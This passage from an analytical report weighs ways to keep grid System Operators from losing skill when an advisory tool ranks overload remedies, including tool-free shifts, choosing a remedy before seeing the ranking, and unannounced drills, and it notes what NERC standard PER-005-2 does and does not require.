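Planned shifts without the tool are closest to what she wanted, and they are the only one of the three options that makes an operator build a picture of the real grid. But if one shift in ten is tool-free, the operator finds 4.8 remedies a year on those shifts and about 2.2 on the others. That total of seven is fewer than the 12.4 he gets with ten simulator runs, and he would need nearly one tool-free shift in four to match it.

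During tool-free shifts, a cautious company would keep the tool running where a colleague can see it and step in if the operator misses something. This adds little expense if a second operator is already in the room. If the company has to bring someone in, and each operator works 180 twelve-hour shifts a year, the 18 tool-free shifts require 216 extra staff hours per operator, for fewer than five additional remedies. The company would also want to schedule these shifts on quiet days, when the operator would practice only on easy overloads.

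The Polish study is a further warning, because its centers had something very like tool-free shifts. The AI was off on many days, and the doctors did worse on those days than they had before it arrived. The study can't show that a different schedule would have helped, but it doesn't support the idea that regular days without a tool are enough to prevent a decline.

Because an advisory tool leaves the decision to the operator, a company has a less time-consuming way to keep operators in practice: it could have them choose their own remedy before they open the ranked list. If this takes three minutes, each operator would spend about 2 hours 20 minutes a year on the 45.6 overloads that the tool would otherwise have solved. He practices on every real overload and still sees the tool's advice before he acts. When his choice differs from the tool's top remedy, he also has a reason to check both.

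This wouldn't work when seconds count, and it could turn into a formality. An operator who knows the list is coming may write down the first remedy he thinks of. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment on breast screening in which doctors detected less when they expected computer support. The company could check for this by using EMS studies to see whether the operators' first choices would have worked. If the share that would have worked falls from 90 to 70 percent over a year, the operators are either losing the skill or no longer trying.

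For a tool that ranks remedies, the best plan is probably to combine the two cheapest measures by having operators choose a remedy before they see the ranking and holding two unannounced drills a year.

### What PER-005-2 requires

PER-005-2 doesn't explicitly require any of these remedies. R1 and R4 set no interval for refreshers, and a simulator session in which operators follow the tool throughout would satisfy R4. The earlier 32-hour minimum covered "drills, exercises or other training", according to a filing by FERC, but it didn't require drills to be unannounced or held without a tool.

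Aviation regulators are more specific about lapsed practice than PER-005-2 is. A US pilot who has gone more than six months without instrument flying can't simply resume it. PER-005-2 has no equivalent rule for a System Operator who hasn't relieved an overload by hand for a year or more.

A company can, however, create such a rule for itself through its training program. R1 requires it to deliver training "according to its training program", so if the program calls for a monthly exercise without the tool, an auditor can check the attendance records. Skipping the exercises then violates R1, which would not be true for a less careful company that had never included them in its program. Shifts worked without the tool are harder to enforce because they count as ordinary work unless the program describes them as training.
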